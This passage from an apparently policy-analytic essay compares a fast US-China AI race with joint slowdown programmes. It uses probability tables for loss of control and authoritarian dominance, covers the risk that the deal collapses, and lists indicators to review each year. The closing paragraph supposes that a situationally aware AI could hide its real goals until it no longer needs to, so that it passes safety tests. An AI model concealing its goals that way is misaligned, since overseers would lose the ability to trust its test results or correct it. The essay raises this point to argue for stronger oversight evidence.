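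We can't get A from the survey, because a power imbalance that favours authoritarianism is much less extreme than a decisive strategic advantage. The survey also had no question about how slowing AI development would change the risk, which matters most here. We can't get r from it either, because the question about harm concerned "losing an AI race", not authoritarian rule. Only about 1.5% of the researchers contacted took part. One useful result is that researchers who expected great harm from authoritarianism and great-power war also tended to expect great harm from outcomes such as the collapse of civilisation.

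Members of Kokotajlo's team guess that, if AI itself doesn't take over, there is a 2% to 20% chance that the head of an AI company will use AI to become a dictator. If that applied to the fast race, where L is 25, this danger alone would account for 1.5 to 15 points of A. The table's 10 points also have to cover a Chinese victory and a coup by an American president, so 10 may be too low. If A for the fast race were really 20, the equalising programme would have the lower A and would be better at any r, assuming it didn't also raise the danger of a company dictatorship. Kokotajlo expects the programme to lower that danger, because several companies and countries would have comparable AI.

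### If AI itself is less dangerous

If L is only 8 in the race and 5 in the equalising programme, with A and W as before, the programme gains 3.3 points and still adds 8 to A, so the break-even r falls to about 0.41. At r = 0.5, racing is slightly better, with a total loss of 14.5 against 15.2 for the programme. A programme that kept compute ratios and also had an L of 5 would still be the best of the three, with a total loss of 11.7.

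Two people can therefore agree about how bad Chinese dominance would be and still want opposite policies, because they disagree about how much danger the equalising programme removes. To be worthwhile, the programme has to lower L by at least 3.7 points at r = 0.5 and 7.7 points at r = 1. Those thresholds are easier to debate than the total risk from AI.

The totals leave out the loss from getting the benefits of superintelligence later. If, as in the earlier estimate, each year of delay loses 0.1 points for someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-run survival and 1 point for someone who cares mainly about people now alive, ten years would lose 1 point for the first and 10 for the second. The table shows the break-even r of the equalising programme once this loss is included.

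| Cost of ten years' delay | L falls from 25 to 12 | L falls from 8 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 0.41 |
| 1 point | 1.5 | 0.29 |
| 10 points | 0.41 | Racing is always better |

The 10-point figure is probably too high for Plan A, which would have AI as good as top human experts by the mid-2030s. Such AI could speed up medical research years before superintelligence arrived. But someone who cares mainly about people now alive and thinks the risk from AI is low has a reasonable case for going fast, even leaving China aside.

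### What each channel adds to A

The next table splits the change in A by cause. Each figure is the percentage-point difference from the fast race, and the split is as much a guess as the totals.

| Cause | Democracies-only slowdown | Joint, same ratios | Joint, equalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower chance that anyone gains a decisive advantage | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| AI lead and compute | +13 | 0 | +7 |
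| Economic growth and factories | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| Weapons | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Surveillance and persuasion | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Failure of American democracy | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| Total change | +15 | +1 | +8 |

The first row is the least certain. It reflects the argument that a programme that prevents an intelligence explosion makes it harder for any state to dominate the rest. Without this effect, A would be 23 under the equalising programme, and its break-even r would fall from 1.7 to about 1.0.

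Compute accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two joint programmes, and negotiators control it more directly than the other parts. The economic figure of 2 is based on the assumption that most of the slow years come before AI can replace most workers. If they came afterwards and China's factories grew faster, the figure could be 6. A would then be 22 under the equalising programme, with a break-even r of 1.1.

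The military figure is small because two effects of a longer transition work against each other. China's advantage in shipyards and drone factories grows with time, but nuclear deterrence becomes harder to defeat when rivals have time to respond. Surveillance mostly helps the Chinese government stay in power, which matters for A only if China gains a decisive advantage.

The figure for American democracy comes from the earlier example, in which the chance that the United States is no longer a democracy when superintelligence arrives is 3% on the fast path and 12% on the slow one. If the country has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage in a race, the 3% adds 1.5 points to A. If a joint programme cuts the chance of a decisive advantage to 30%, the 12% adds 3.6 points, about 2 more than in the race.

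### If the deal collapses

The L and A of a joint programme are averages over futures in which the deal holds and futures in which it doesn't. If p is the chance of collapse, then

L = (1 − p) × L if the deal holds + p × L if it collapses

and the same goes for A. The following inputs produce the 12 and 18 in the main table for the equalising programme.

| Outcome | Chance | L | A | Cost at r = 0.5 |
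|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deal holds | 76% | 6 | 12 | 13.2 |
| It collapses early | 10% | 25 | 25 | 38.7 |
| It collapses late | 14% | 35 | 45 | 58.7 |

The 24% chance of collapse is the earlier figure for a new race in which nobody has destroyed the extra compute. The calculation counts all other failures as if the deal had held, which favours the programme.

At r = 0.5, the programme is better than the race until the chance of collapse reaches about 49%. At r = 1, the limit is about 35%, because a collapse helps China more than it hurts safety. If the programme kept compute ratios the same, the limit would be considerably higher, because China would be weaker in the race that followed a collapse.

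An early collapse is 7 points worse than never having tried, and a late one is 27 points worse. A late collapse is worse because by then the world has more compute and China has a larger share of it. At r = 0.5, the programme's loss would be 19.3 points if every collapse came early and 24.1 if every collapse came late.

Kokotajlo is more optimistic about a collapse. He thinks it would leave the world no worse off than if there had been no deal, because governments would probably destroy the new compute and safety research would have advanced in the meantime. He worries more that regulators will approve a dangerous AI system by mistake while the deal is still in force, most likely in the early years, when they have little experience. That danger makes up most of the 6 points of L in the first row. The risk of error is therefore highest in the years when a collapse would do the least harm,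 which is a reason to raise the ceiling on AI capability very slowly at first.

Collapse matters even more if AI is not very dangerous without a deal. An L of 5 under the programme could come from a risk of 1% if the deal holds and 18% if it collapses and a very fast race follows. If the chance of collapse rose from 24% to 41%, the programme would no longer lower L.

### What to review each year

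A government doesn't have to decide at the start how long to go slowly. Suppose the equalising programme lowers L by 3 points in its first year and by a fifth less each year after that, which adds up to about 13 points in ten years. A rises by 0.8 points a year, and each year of delay does another 0.1 points of harm. Going slowly is then worthwhile for nine years at r = 0.5 and for six at r = 1. At r = 2, someone who fears authoritarian dominance twice as much as loss of control would reject the full ten years but should still want the first three.

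The weak point is the assumption that most of the safety gains come early. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve the problem alone in a decade. He expects the largest gains once researchers have human-level AI systems they can trust, which could do much of the remaining work within a few years. If he is right, L might hardly fall for several years and then fall quickly, and a government that stopped after a few disappointing years would have accepted the downsides of delay without getting the benefit. The yearly review should therefore compare the whole remaining path with the alternative of speeding up now. Kokotajlo says his group's modelling gave a best length not far from ten years.

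The thresholds in the next table are illustrative. The two governments should agree on the actual ones before the programme starts, because afterwards each will be tempted to choose thresholds that suit it.

| Indicator | Expected reading | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious failures in independent safety tests | Fewer each year | A new kind of failure that nobody can explain | Slow down or pause |
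| Share of pre-deal chips that inspectors have found | 98.5% | Below 97% | Stop raising the capability ceiling until they find the rest |
| American share of the two countries' compute | Falls by 2.7 points a year | Falls by more than 4 points in a year | Renegotiate the shares |
| Growth of AI-run industry | Similar in both countries | One country grows 10% faster in a year | Renegotiate the growth permits |
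| Nuclear forces | Both countries can retaliate | One country may lose that ability | Negotiate limits on the new weapon or sensor |
| American electoral democracy score | About 0.74, as in 2025 | Below 0.6 | Put tighter legal limits on the president's control of AI |
| Political support for the deal | Survives elections and changes of leader | A likely successor promises to leave | Tighten the exit rules and stop adding compute |

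If inspectors had found only 97% of the chips, twice as many would be hidden as Plan A expects. The compute figures apply to a programme that equalises the two countries' compute. If the countries had instead agreed to keep their existing compute ratio, any lasting change in it would be a reason to renegotiate.

Governments should renegotiate when L is still falling but A is rising faster than they expected. In the breakdown of A above, compute shares add 7 points under the equalising programme, and different terms could remove most of those points without reducing safety. Speeding up would also stop A from rising, but it would forgo the remaining fall in L. A larger Chinese navy is a poor reason to speed up AI, because new AI takes years to turn into usable military force.

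Speeding up makes sense when more time no longer lowers L by enough to justify the delay. Kokotajlo gives another case, in which several independent lines of evidence show that AI systems have the goals their developers intended, and the next American administration has already said it will end the pause. Going faster under the existing rules might then be safer than a sudden race a year later. He would also want a plan faster than Plan A if a ten-year slowdown meant simply trusting the Chinese Communist Party not to take over the world.

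He would go more slowly if safety research were going badly, if society were struggling to cope with the changes, or if the deal looked stable enough to last longer. If agreements could reliably last for decades, he might prefer something closer to a complete halt.

After a drop in the American democracy score, it would be safer to limit the president's control over AI first, and to raise the ceiling only once those limits work. Finishing quickly, while the country is still a democracy, would give superintelligence to a president who is already weakening Congress and the courts, when fewer institutions are left to restrain him.

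Safety tests are the hardest indicator to interpret. An AI system that understands its situation might hide its real goals until it no longer needs to, so fewer failures could mean that AI has become safer or that it has become better at passing tests. Governments should therefore not speed up because of test results alone. They should also ask for evidence that is harder to fake, such as what researchers find when they examine a system's internal workings for its plans, and have rival companies and countries check that evidence.
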